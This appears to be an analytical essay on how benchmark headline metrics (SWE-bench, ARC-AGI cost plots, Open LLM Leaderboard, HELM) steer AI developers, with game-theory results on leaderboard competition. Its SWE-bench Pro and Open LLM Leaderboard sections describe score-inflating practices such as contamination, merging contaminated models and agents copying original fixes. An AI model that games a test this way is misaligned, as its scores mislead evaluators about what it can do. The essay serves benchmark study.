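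The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divides its scores by this baseline, so if maintainers would approve a model's patches for 34% of tasks, METR reports 50%.

After this adjustment, the approval rate was on average 24 points below the pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches. Their reasons ranged from poor style to not fixing the reported problem. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, since human contributors normally get feedback and can revise their work. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

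METR's results for individual models offer some evidence about what developers were aiming for. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost equally, passing the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 tasks. But METR found that Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and that GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than Anthropic's models. A developer interested only in the pass rate would have had no reason to make the code cleaner. Anthropic may have done so because paying programmers complain about messy code, though cleaner code could also be a side effect of other training.

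The gap between the pass rate and the approval rate is well established, but it is uncertain whether the gap has grown. It should have grown if developers were optimizing the pass rate at the expense of everything else. METR estimates that the pass rate rose 9.6 points a year faster than the approval rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

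### SWE-bench Pro kept the same metric

When OpenAI stopped using Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose public set has 731 tasks in several programming languages. The tasks are much larger, with human-written fixes averaging 107 lines of code, compared with about 17 in METR's sample from Verified. OpenAI found less contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

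But Pro differed from Verified only in its questions. Its designers again took tasks and hidden tests from the histories of software projects and used the share of tasks passed as the headline metric. Yu and colleagues found weak tests about as often in Pro as in Verified, even though Pro was much harder for models.

By July 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An audit by AI agents and a researcher found faults in 27.4% of tasks, and a panel of engineers found them in 34.1%.

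The score of 80.3% is suspiciously high. Only about 4% to 9% of the tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass. A model that failed all the other broken tasks could score at most about 77%. The best models must therefore have passed some tasks with unfair or misleading requirements, whether by luck, by remembering the answer or by looking it up.

OpenAI stood to benefit from both withdrawals. Anthropic's models had led Verified for most of its history, according to METR. On Pro, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points in Artificial Analysis' ranking of coding agents, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro in June because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. After DeepSWE replaced Pro, Codex ranked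 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

### Grading by maintainers' standards

The larger change came in October, when Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, a test from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. FrontierCode estimates whether a maintainer would accept a patch. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, each spending over 40 hours per task. Besides correctness, the criteria cover requirements such as following a project's conventions and fixing every instance of a bug when the issue mentions only one.

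In Artificial Analysis' version, described in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a patch that fails any essential check gets zero. One that passes them all gets between 70% and 100%, depending on how many of the lesser checks it meets. A headline score now includes code quality, which the pass rate did not measure. Artificial Analysis still reports cost, token use and running time separately.

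Scores on the new test are much lower. Claude Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode 2.0 at its release with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. This test also has a weakness, because a language model grades part of the work and developers could learn what it scores highly. Artificial Analysis also checks whether agents looked up the original fix and gives them zero if they did.

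If headline metrics influence what developers optimize for, code quality should now improve faster than it did under the plain pass rate. Artificial Analysis adopted FrontierCode too recently for anyone to know whether it has.

Developers have not agreed on a replacement for Verified in their announcements. Anthropic kept using it after OpenAI stopped. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic screened Verified, Pro and a multilingual version for signs of memorization and left the suspect tasks out of its headline numbers. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opened with completed projects, including software migrations and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rather than a coding score. News coverage still emphasized scores. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) led with the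 models' benchmark records and lower price.

### The case for the pass rate

The pass rate exaggerated models' results, but it could still have been a good target because fixing bugs is useful work. Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed." It had earlier described the test as realistic, because a model gets the same code and issue that a maintainer would see, and judged its error rate to be relatively low.

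The corrected scores support this view. After Yu and colleagues made the tests stricter, the best agent on Verified still resolved 65.4% of tasks. DeepSeek-v4-Flash resolved 66.8% of tasks in Chen and colleagues' disguised projects. Both scores are about twice GPT-4o's uncorrected 33.2% from August 2024. On Pro, the best models started at 23.3%, and Opus 4.8 later scored 73.0% without access to the published fixes. These corrections address different problems, though, so a model would presumably score lower if all of them were applied at once.

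Better evidence would come from tests that developers had no chance to optimize for. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tracks progress on Pro since GPT-4o, which OpenAI released before Pro existed. Any gains among models that predate Pro must have come from more general improvement, including whatever developers learned by working on Verified. Later gains are harder to interpret because developers could have been optimizing for Pro by then.

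FrontierCode 2.0 offers another comparison because its tasks are new and unpublished. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led on both this version and the previous one, so their strong performance carried over to new tasks. Among the eight models compared, SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. Its developer may have tuned it to the older test, or it may just struggle with larger tasks.

Models with high pass rates were not always useful in practice. In early 2025, when the best models completed 40% to 52% of Verified tasks, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The pass rate may have led AI developers to focus on small, well-described repairs before the broader skills that professional programmers needed.

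It is also unclear how much of the later progress the pass rate caused. The general rise in coding ability can be explained at least as well by the fact that coding tools are a large business and programming is easy to train models on. Customer demand is a better explanation for the improvement in Anthropic's code quality, because the pass rate did not measure quality.

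## Putting cost beside the score on ARC-AGI and agent leaderboards

The pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, like most accuracy scores, does not reflect how much a developer spent to achieve it. Spending more on each question is often the easiest way to raise such a score. The organizers of ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, responded by moving cost per task into their leaderboard's main display. If headline metrics influence developers more than secondary ones do, developers should have started to focus more on cost.

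### How extra computation raises accuracy

A developer can have a model answer the same question repeatedly and submit the most common answer. Suppose a model is right in 60% of independent attempts at a yes-or-no question. The majority answer from three attempts is right 65% of the time, from five 68%, and from 25 about 85%. Voting lowers accuracy on yes-or-no questions that the model usually gets wrong. Twenty-five attempts cost 25 times as much as one, but a table that lists only accuracy scores leaves out the added cost.

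Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, but this uses more tokens, and customers pay for each one. ARC Prize (2025), the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, reports an extreme case in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000.

### OpenAI's o3 preview

The researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorized answers should help little. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), while GPT-4o scored 5%.

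Cost was already a concern before o3. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write thousands of candidate programs per puzzle and scored 43% for $40,000. That figure comes from *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, a copy of ARC Prize's table of outside submissions. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* set a limit of $10,000 per entry and offered to refund up to $2,500 for a new record. ARC Prize meant the gap between the limit and the refund to encourage participants to optimize their code.

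On December 20, 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced results for a preview of the o3 model on 100 semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize doesn't publish these puzzles, but it sends them to companies' servers for testing. The costs below come from the current version of ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
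| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The larger run solved about 12 more puzzles and cost about $453,000 more, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. It gave the cheaper run first place on its public leaderboard, while the larger run exceeded the spending limit. It also announced that efficiency was "now a required metric" when reporting performance.

The dollar figures are much less certain than the scores. The o3 preview had no price of its own, so ARC Prize used the prices of other OpenAI models and later revised them. On launch day, Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 each. In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) put the six-sample run on the semi-private puzzles at $200 per puzzle. ARC Prize later switched to the price of o3-pro, which lowered that figure to $26, although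 the model's work had not changed. At $200 per puzzle, the run would have cost $20,000 and exceeded the limit it had supposedly met.

OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. The Decoder reported that this version scored 41% on the same test with low reasoning effort and 53% with medium, well below the preview's scores.

### The cost-accuracy frontier

ARC Prize launched a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and published costs with the scores. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* reports that OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1% at $200 per puzzle, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3% at $0.004 per puzzle, 1/50,000 of the cost.

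The main display on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* is now a scatter plot of score against cost per task. Lines connect each model's results at different levels of reasoning. Three hypothetical agents illustrate how to read such a plot.

| Agent | Accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Wren | 50% | $0.10 |
| Heron | 70% | $1.00 |
| Kite | 65% | $3.00 |

Kite comes second on accuracy, but Heron is both cheaper and more accurate, so there is no reason to choose Kite if only accuracy and cost matter. Wren and Heron form the cost-accuracy frontier, also called the Pareto frontier: the agents that no other agent beats on one measure without losing on the other. The choice between them depends on how much an extra correct answer is worth.

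A user can also send half the tasks at random to Wren and half to Heron, which gives 60% accuracy at an average cost of $0.55. A new agent that costs $0.55 therefore has to score above 60% to improve on what users can already get. Researchers often draw the frontier as a line through such mixtures.

The cheapest agent is always on the frontier, however inaccurate, because no other agent costs less. This is a weakness of the frontier as a target, since a developer could claim a place on it with an agent that costs a fraction of a cent to run and solves almost nothing. Readers of the plot would easily see how little the agent solves, but readers of a press release might not.

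Developers can also improve their position by cutting prices, without any engineering. ARC Prize calculates costs from companies' retail prices, so a company that halves its price halves its model's cost on the plot.

### Cost on agent leaderboards

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues argued, before ARC Prize did, that evaluations of agents must control for cost. They ran each agent five times on the 164 programming problems in HumanEval and plotted average accuracy against average total cost. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) summarizes their argument that, without this control, agents can pursue tiny gains with unlimited calls to a model, and that simple changes can eliminate many of those calls with little loss of accuracy.

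Kapoor and others then built a leaderboard that records both cost and score, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. The most expensive model was on the cost-score frontier in only one benchmark, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, in seven benchmarks, though being cheap gave it an advantage. GPT-5 and the low-effort version of o4-mini were each on it in four.

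Prices account for some of these results. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the team compared accuracy with the number of tokens used, but for only one when they compared it with dollar cost. More reasoning often lowered accuracy, so developers can't rely on it to raise a score.

Not every agent leaderboard reports cost beside the score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a popular test of agents that work through a computer's command line. In March 2026, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* noted that Terminal-Bench 2.0's leaderboard, which listed 101 agents, lacked the detail needed to track the cost of each run. Measuring cost is also expensive, since evaluating one agent on eight of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks cost a median of about $800.

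### Scores and costs since the o3 preview

The best scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly in 2025, at very different costs.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | o1-pro | 1% | $200 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the Kaggle competition | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77 |
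| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 |

NVARC's result comes from a separate private set of puzzles, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) pointed out that Poetiq's system beat Deep Think on both score and cost, which makes Deep Think a real example of an agent like Kite.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games that have no instructions. ARC Prize had planned to score it by comparing how many actions people and models need, so the score would include efficiency, measured in actions rather than dollars.

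On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two main results. With ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000. With a scaffold that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. Both costs are for complete runs rather than single games.

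Astra's costs generally fell as its reasoning effort rose. With the standard scaffold, it scored 38.6% for $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,000 at maximum effort. The extra reasoning reduced the number of moves, and therefore the number of calls to the model. A developer trying only to raise the score would also have lowered the cost.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest results, from December 4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the scaffold that preserves reasoning and 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard scaffold with 81.2%. The article gives no costs for these scores.

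### Systems built to a cost limit

ARC Prize's competitions on Kaggle, a site for data science contests, provide the strongest evidence that a cost rule can change what people build. The 2025 Grand Prize required a score of 85% at about $2.50 per puzzle. Entrants had no internet access during the test, so they couldn't call a large commercial model. The winning team, NVARC, combined small models that continued to train during the test.

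For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* again required a score of 85% within Kaggle's computing limits. In July, the leaderboard page listed a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. According to Faisal, four teams passed 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. If the budget stayed the same, Chen's system solved nearly four times the previous year's share of puzzles for at most $50.

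The teams had to stay within the limit, and once they did, they competed on accuracy. Plotting cost, by contrast, only gives developers a reason to reduce it. The competition shows that people will build cheap systems when expensive ones can't win, but it provides little evidence about companies that can spend as much as they like.

### What developers did without a binding limit

Some small developers clearly advertise their costs. The startup Poetiq has repeatedly quoted cost alongside its scores. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), the company reported 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for less than $8 each, using GPT-5.2. It also reported more than 40% on the original ARC-AGI for under a cent per puzzle, using a small open-weight model.

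Vakde, an independent researcher, went further and put the cost in the title of a blog post. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde's stated reasons for the work are learning from few examples and making experiments cheaper. Neither depends on ARC Prize's plot, though the plot makes the result much easier to appreciate.

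Poetiq got its best verified score by repeatedly generating and checking answers with Gemini 3 Pro. This raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and increased the cost per puzzle about 38-fold. Displaying the cost did not stop the company from spending more, and TechTalks still reported the result as first place.

There is even less sign of a change at the largest companies. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported ARC-AGI scores in their model documentation during 2025. This confirms that they cared about the test, but doesn't show whether they cared about its cost axis. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it highlighted the 99.9% score, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). That was also the cheaper of the two main results, so the choice doesn't show whether score or cost mattered more to OpenAI.

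OpenAI's reaction to an earlier result, GPT-5.6 Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 score, is more informative. In July 2026, it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The settings preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI also mentioned improved efficiency, but put the score in the title. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from a second scaffold with the same two features. OpenAI's influence on the test seems to have been at least as strong as the test's influence on OpenAI.

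ARC Prize also seems to enforce its spending limit less strictly than in 2024, when the limit excluded o3's score of 87.5%. In September 2026, its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still stated that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. But that month ARC Prize published Astra's results, from runs costing between $17,000 and $48,000, and presented them as leaderboard records.

Familiarity with the puzzles may also have made models cheaper to run on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct color names for ARC grids, although the prompt contained only numbers. It concluded that the model's training data probably included a lot of ARC material, and that models were overfitting to the test, whether deliberately or not. The Decoder described labs as tuning their systems to ARC's logic. A model trained on similar puzzles presumably needs less trial and error,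 so its cost could fall on ARC-AGI without falling as much on customers' work.

Cost has become an explicit target in research on scaffolds. *ParetoSaddler* (2026) presents a method for improving scaffolds on both quality and cost, which can also minimize cost while keeping quality above a set level. One rival method in its experiments records cost but does not use it to choose between candidates. On a small scale, the two methods show the difference between treating cost as a headline metric and treating it as a secondary one, although the researchers had practical reasons to save money with or without a leaderboard.

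### Falling prices across the industry

AI would have become much cheaper even if ARC Prize had never plotted cost. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They compared the lowest cost, at different dates, of reaching various scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original (0.53⁴) after a year.

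In one example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. Companies usually report only accuracy on GPQA Diamond, so showing cost beside the score is unlikely to explain the decline.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline, 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes it to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. The algorithms alone account for about a 3-fold improvement a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down. That would explain why costs fall fastest at first, by 66% a quarter, and at about half that rate two years later. Investor subsidies could also lower prices without making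 the models cheaper to run.

The timing also makes it less likely that ARC Prize's display caused the decline. Roodman and Bye have rougher evidence of a similar rate going back to November 2021, more than three years before ARC Prize made efficiency a required metric. Costs on ARC-AGI itself were also falling before then. On December 18, 2024, two days before the o3 announcement, Jeremy Berman submitted a system that scored 53.6% for $2,900. Greenblatt's 43% score had cost nearly 14 times as much six months earlier.

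## Scores averaged over many tests

A plot of accuracy against cost lets readers decide how much each matters. With a composite score, the designers make that decision by combining the results of several tests into one number, using a plain or weighted average. The weights they choose determine which tests can raise a model's rank, and anything left out of the average becomes a secondary metric.

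### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, launched the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. Anyone could submit a model, and Hugging Face ran the same tests on each one and ranked the models by average score. Clémentine Fourrier, a researcher who worked on the leaderboard, puts the total at 11,000 models in two years.

Dataku's *The LLM leaderboard is dead, long live the leaderboard* lists the six tests that the first version of the leaderboard eventually averaged. MMLU covered academic subjects, ARC-Challenge (unrelated to ARC-AGI) covered school science, and GSM8K covered school mathematics. HellaSwag and Winogrande tested common sense, and TruthfulQA tested whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

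The questions were public, and many submissions came from hobbyists who had fine-tuned small models. Some of the training collections they shared contained questions from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, so people could contaminate a model unintentionally. Contamination also spread through merging, which combines the weights of two or more existing models, typically by some kind of averaging, without further training. People merged highly ranked models and then merged the results, so if one of the original models had learned the test questions, the models derived from it could score higher too. By early 2024, merged models were common near the top of the leaderboard, and Hugging Face let readers hide them.

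These merges are in one respect better evidence of a headline metric's influence than anything large companies did. Hobbyists without customers had little commercial reason to prefer one merge to another, and the average score was a free way to choose. But the ranking was also nearly the only feedback they could get, so they may have followed it because they had nothing better.

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests with harder ones. MMLU-Pro and GPQA ask difficult academic questions, MATH Level 5 contains competition mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and MuSR require several steps of reasoning. IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit. Hugging Face also changed the scale so that random guessing earned 0 and a perfect result earned 100. If guessing gives b%, a raw score of s% becomes

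100 × (s − b) / (100 − b)

| Test | Score from guessing | A raw score of 40% becomes | Value of one more raw point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (4 options) | 25% | 20 | 1.33 |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 10% | 33 | 1.11 |
| MATH Level 5 (open answers) | 0% | 40 | 1.00 |

The new scale stops lucky guesses from inflating the average. It also gives developers slightly more incentive to work on GPQA than on MATH when a raw point on either takes the same effort, because the GPQA point now counts a third more.

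The average also rewarded formatting. In February 2025, according to TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face found that its software had rejected some correct MATH answers because of how models had written them. It rescored 3,751 submissions, and the average MATH result rose by 4.66 points. Because MATH was one of six tests, this raised the average composite score by less than 0.8 points, yet some models moved more than 200 places. Before the correction, a developer could presumably have gained as many places by training a model to write its answers in the form the software expected.

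Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in March 2025, saying that the tests were becoming obsolete as models changed and that the ranking could encourage progress in irrelevant directions. The maintainers therefore believed that their headline number steered development, but this was a judgment, not something they measured. In a post on the company's site, burtenshaw directed readers to other leaderboards, starting with Arena. Hugging Face has since launched Community Evals, a feature that doesn't need an overall average. It lets each benchmark host its own leaderboard, as Dominguez reports in *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*.

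### HELM and its seven metrics

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models began in November 2022 with a much broader idea of what to publish. Its project HELM, introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, measured seven things where it could:

- accuracy
- calibration
- robustness, or whether small changes such as typing errors alter the answers
- fairness, or whether a change of dialect or of the people mentioned alters them
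- bias, such as stereotypes in the text a model writes
- toxicity, or offensive text
- efficiency, or the time and computation a model needs

A year later, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) introduced *HELM Lite*, a cheaper successor that measured only capabilities. They had found that their simple measures of robustness and fairness rose and fell with accuracy, so the extra tests added little. That is a sensible reason to drop the tests, but it also means that developers could have raised their robustness and fairness scores by improving accuracy, without working on either property directly.

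Calibration disappeared for a different reason. HELM could measure it only with the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, and companies no longer revealed these for many newer commercial models. Evidently, a calibration score on a respected leaderboard was not enough reason for companies to keep supplying the data. This is only modest evidence that secondary metrics have little influence, because companies may have had strong reasons to hide the probabilities, which can, for example, help a competitor copy a model.

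HELM Lite's headline metric was the mean win rate. A model's win rate on a test is the share of the other models that it beats, and the mean win rate averages these shares across all the tests. Liang and colleagues preferred this to averaging the scores directly because the tests used different scales. Its weakness is that a model's result depends on which other models are in the table.

Suppose Oak beats Pine on the first two of three tests, so Oak leads. The organizers then add two more models. Both lose to Oak and Pine on the first two tests, but on the third Pine comes first and Oak last. Oak's win rates are now 100%, 100% and 0%, an average of 67%. Pine's are 67%, 67% and 100%, an average of 78%. Pine has overtaken Oak although neither model has changed.

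HELM's later leaderboards kept some of the original breadth in separate tables. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five benchmarks covering six kinds of risk, including violence, fraud and discrimination, and tested 24 models. In 2025, HELM's capabilities leaderboard switched from the mean win rate to the mean score, partly because tiny differences on one test could change the win rate. *HELM Arabic* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) also reports a mean score. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project since June 1, 2026, and will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards.

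HELM's history mostly shows what evaluators thought was worth measuring, and much less about what developers did with the results. One clue is that some accuracy scores in HELM Lite were lower than those the developers had published. Liang and colleagues point out that developers write their own prompts and sometimes let a model reason at length or take the most common of several answers. A company with a higher score of its own has little reason to quote HELM's, so its announcements are weak evidence of whether its staff read HELM's toxicity or calibration scores.

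### How weights direct effort

A small calculation makes the effect of weights easier to see. It is an illustration and does not come from data on any real company. A developer has 10 units of effort to divide between two skills. If it spends x₁ on the first and x₂ on the second, the leaderboard gives it a score of

w₁ log(1 + x₁) + w₂ log(1 + x₂)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Because of the logarithm, each further unit spent on a skill adds less than the one before.

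The developer does best when a little more effort on either skill would raise the score by the same amount, which means w₁/(1 + x₁) = w₂/(1 + x₂). With x₁ + x₂ = 10, this gives x₁ = 12w₁ − 1 and x₂ = 12w₂ − 1, as long as neither is negative.

| Weight of first skill | Weight of second skill | Effort on first | Effort on second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
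| 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |

The developer puts no effort into the second skill when its weight is below one twelfth, because so small a weight does not justify taking effort away from the first. An evaluator who adds a safety test to a composite at 5% may therefore get no work on safety. The exact threshold depends on this formula and this budget, so it does not apply to real leaderboards, but they could well have the same problem.

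Spillovers between skills can change what a developer works on. Suppose each unit spent on the first skill also adds half a unit to the second. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the developer now spends all 10 units on the first skill. The second still gets 5 units from the spillover, up from 1.4 without it.

Buyers may also read other columns. Suppose the leaderboard gives the second skill no weight, but 30% of the developer's income depends on customers who care only about that skill. If the same logarithms describe what customers value, the developer will put 7.4 units of effort into the first skill and 2.6 into the second. It would choose the same amounts if it had no such customers and the leaderboard used weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so someone who saw only how it divided its effort could not tell the two cases apart.

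### A competition that never settles

The developer in this example has no rivals, but *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies several developers competing in the same ranking. Each developer has a model with a fixed underlying ability and can pay for training that raises the model's benchmark score. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of that training.

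Their main question is whether the competition has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. The argument that it may have none runs as follows:

1. In any equilibrium, the models must rank in order of ability. If a weaker model were ahead, the stronger one could overtake it at a cost no greater than the weaker one had paid for its lead.
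2. The weakest model therefore comes last anyway, and its developer spends nothing. The next weakest is safely above it without spending, so its developer spends nothing either, and so on up the table.
3. The only possible equilibrium is thus one in which nobody trains for the benchmark.
4. But if some developer can overtake the model above it for less than the higher place is worth, that developer will do so. Then no equilibrium exists.

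Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4, and the runner-up can take the lead with training that costs 2. If it does, it gains 4 overall. The former leader then trains a little to regain first place. The runner-up has now spent 2 and is back in second place, so it would have been better off not training. But if it stops, the leader can stop too, and the runner-up could then gain by training again.

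The paper's abstract states without qualification that current benchmarks induce games without a Nash equilibrium, but the theorem applies only when at least one place in the ranking is worth more than the effort needed to gain it. Chen and colleagues do not measure what a place is worth to any company. The condition is easy to believe where models are close together, as on an old test that all the leaders have mastered or a new one that they all fail. The theorem also covers only definite choices of effort, so an equilibrium may still exist in which developers choose their effort at random.

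### Tuning every model before the test

Chen and colleagues' remedy is tune-before-test, in which the evaluator trains every submitted model on the same small set of task examples before scoring it. A developer that has secretly prepared its model loses most of the advantage, because its rivals now get similar preparation and a model that is already prepared gains less from further training.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers trained five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande and fitted a curve to each model's progress. Without common tuning, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking, but after 3,000 steps of common tuning, it would take at least 384,668. The second number is uncertain because the curves were fitted to runs of about 3,000 steps and extended more than a hundredfold. The experiment also uses model size as a stand-in for ability and compares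 only models from one family, whose earlier preparation was probably similar.

The proof also assumes that a stronger model's advantage in training does not shrink as the target score rises. If weaker models caught up more easily near the top of the scale, the ranking after tuning might not reflect ability. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tuning costs money and blurs the difference between what a model can already do and how quickly it adapts. An evaluator also can't tune a commercial model unless the company provides a way to do it.

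Even if tune-before-test works perfectly, it only makes the existing tests harder to game and gives developers no reason to work on skills the tests leave out. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues prove that if a fixed, published set of tests has gaps, it cannot guarantee that the developer's best choice is also best for society. They propose that evaluators keep their tests private and draw some at random.

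A developer that doesn't know which tests are coming has to prepare for everything it thinks might be tested, which could include skills the evaluator has no test for. This uncertainty decreases as each round reveals more about the evaluator's pool of tests. Drawing 40 tests a round instead of 10 roughly halves the random error in the score, but reveals information about the pool four times as fast. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators keep adding new kinds of task.

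### Catching up without becoming alike

Developers care about rank in Chen and colleagues' model and about the published score in Truong and colleagues'. In Raman and colleagues' model, they care about their expected win rate against rivals, minus what they spend. A developer who cares about rank gains nothing from an improvement until it carries the model past a rival, and then gains a great deal. When developers care about win rate, their payoff rises smoothly, because a slightly better model wins slightly more often. Raman and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if returns to investment diminish fast enough. Whether competition can reach an equilibrium therefore depends partly on what developers want, and all three papers rely on assumptions about that.

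In this model, the outcome depends on what developers are good at as well as on the leaderboard's weights, so sharing the same weights does not have to make developers alike. In one example, the leaderboard weights two skills equally, but each developer is four times as productive at one skill as at the other. There is an equilibrium in which each developer works only on its own strength. In another example, the weights are 0.35 and 0.65, and two developers with very different methods end up with almost the same mix of skills.

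The Arena data show a similar mixture. Developers tended to improve most in the categories where they were furthest behind. This held for 10 of the 12 developers, and the pattern was strongest for models with low overall ratings. Raman and colleagues checked whether the pattern was only regression to the mean, in which an unluckily low rating tends to be followed by a higher one, and concluded that noise alone did not explain it.

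Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. Still, developers kept distinct strengths and weaknesses. Raman and colleagues adjusted the ratings for each developer's overall strength and each category's overall difficulty. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was then either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. For instance, Cohere was consistently strong in creative writing, and Anthropic was consistently weak in the English category.

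A developer's results are not independent from quarter to quarter, since its best model may stay the same for months and its successor usually inherits much of its design. If each quarter were an independent coin toss, practically none of the 104 combinations would be so consistent. Still, the persistent strengths suggest that a shared headline metric leaves developers considerable freedom. They could also reflect commercial choices or the skills each company found easiest to improve.

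### How many tests to train on

The most direct way to game a composite score is to train on its test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* asks how many of the tests a developer would have to train on to reach first place. It treats a leaderboard as an election in which each test is a voter that ranks the models. Training on a test is then like bribing a voter, a problem researchers have studied for years in social choice, the theory of collective decisions.

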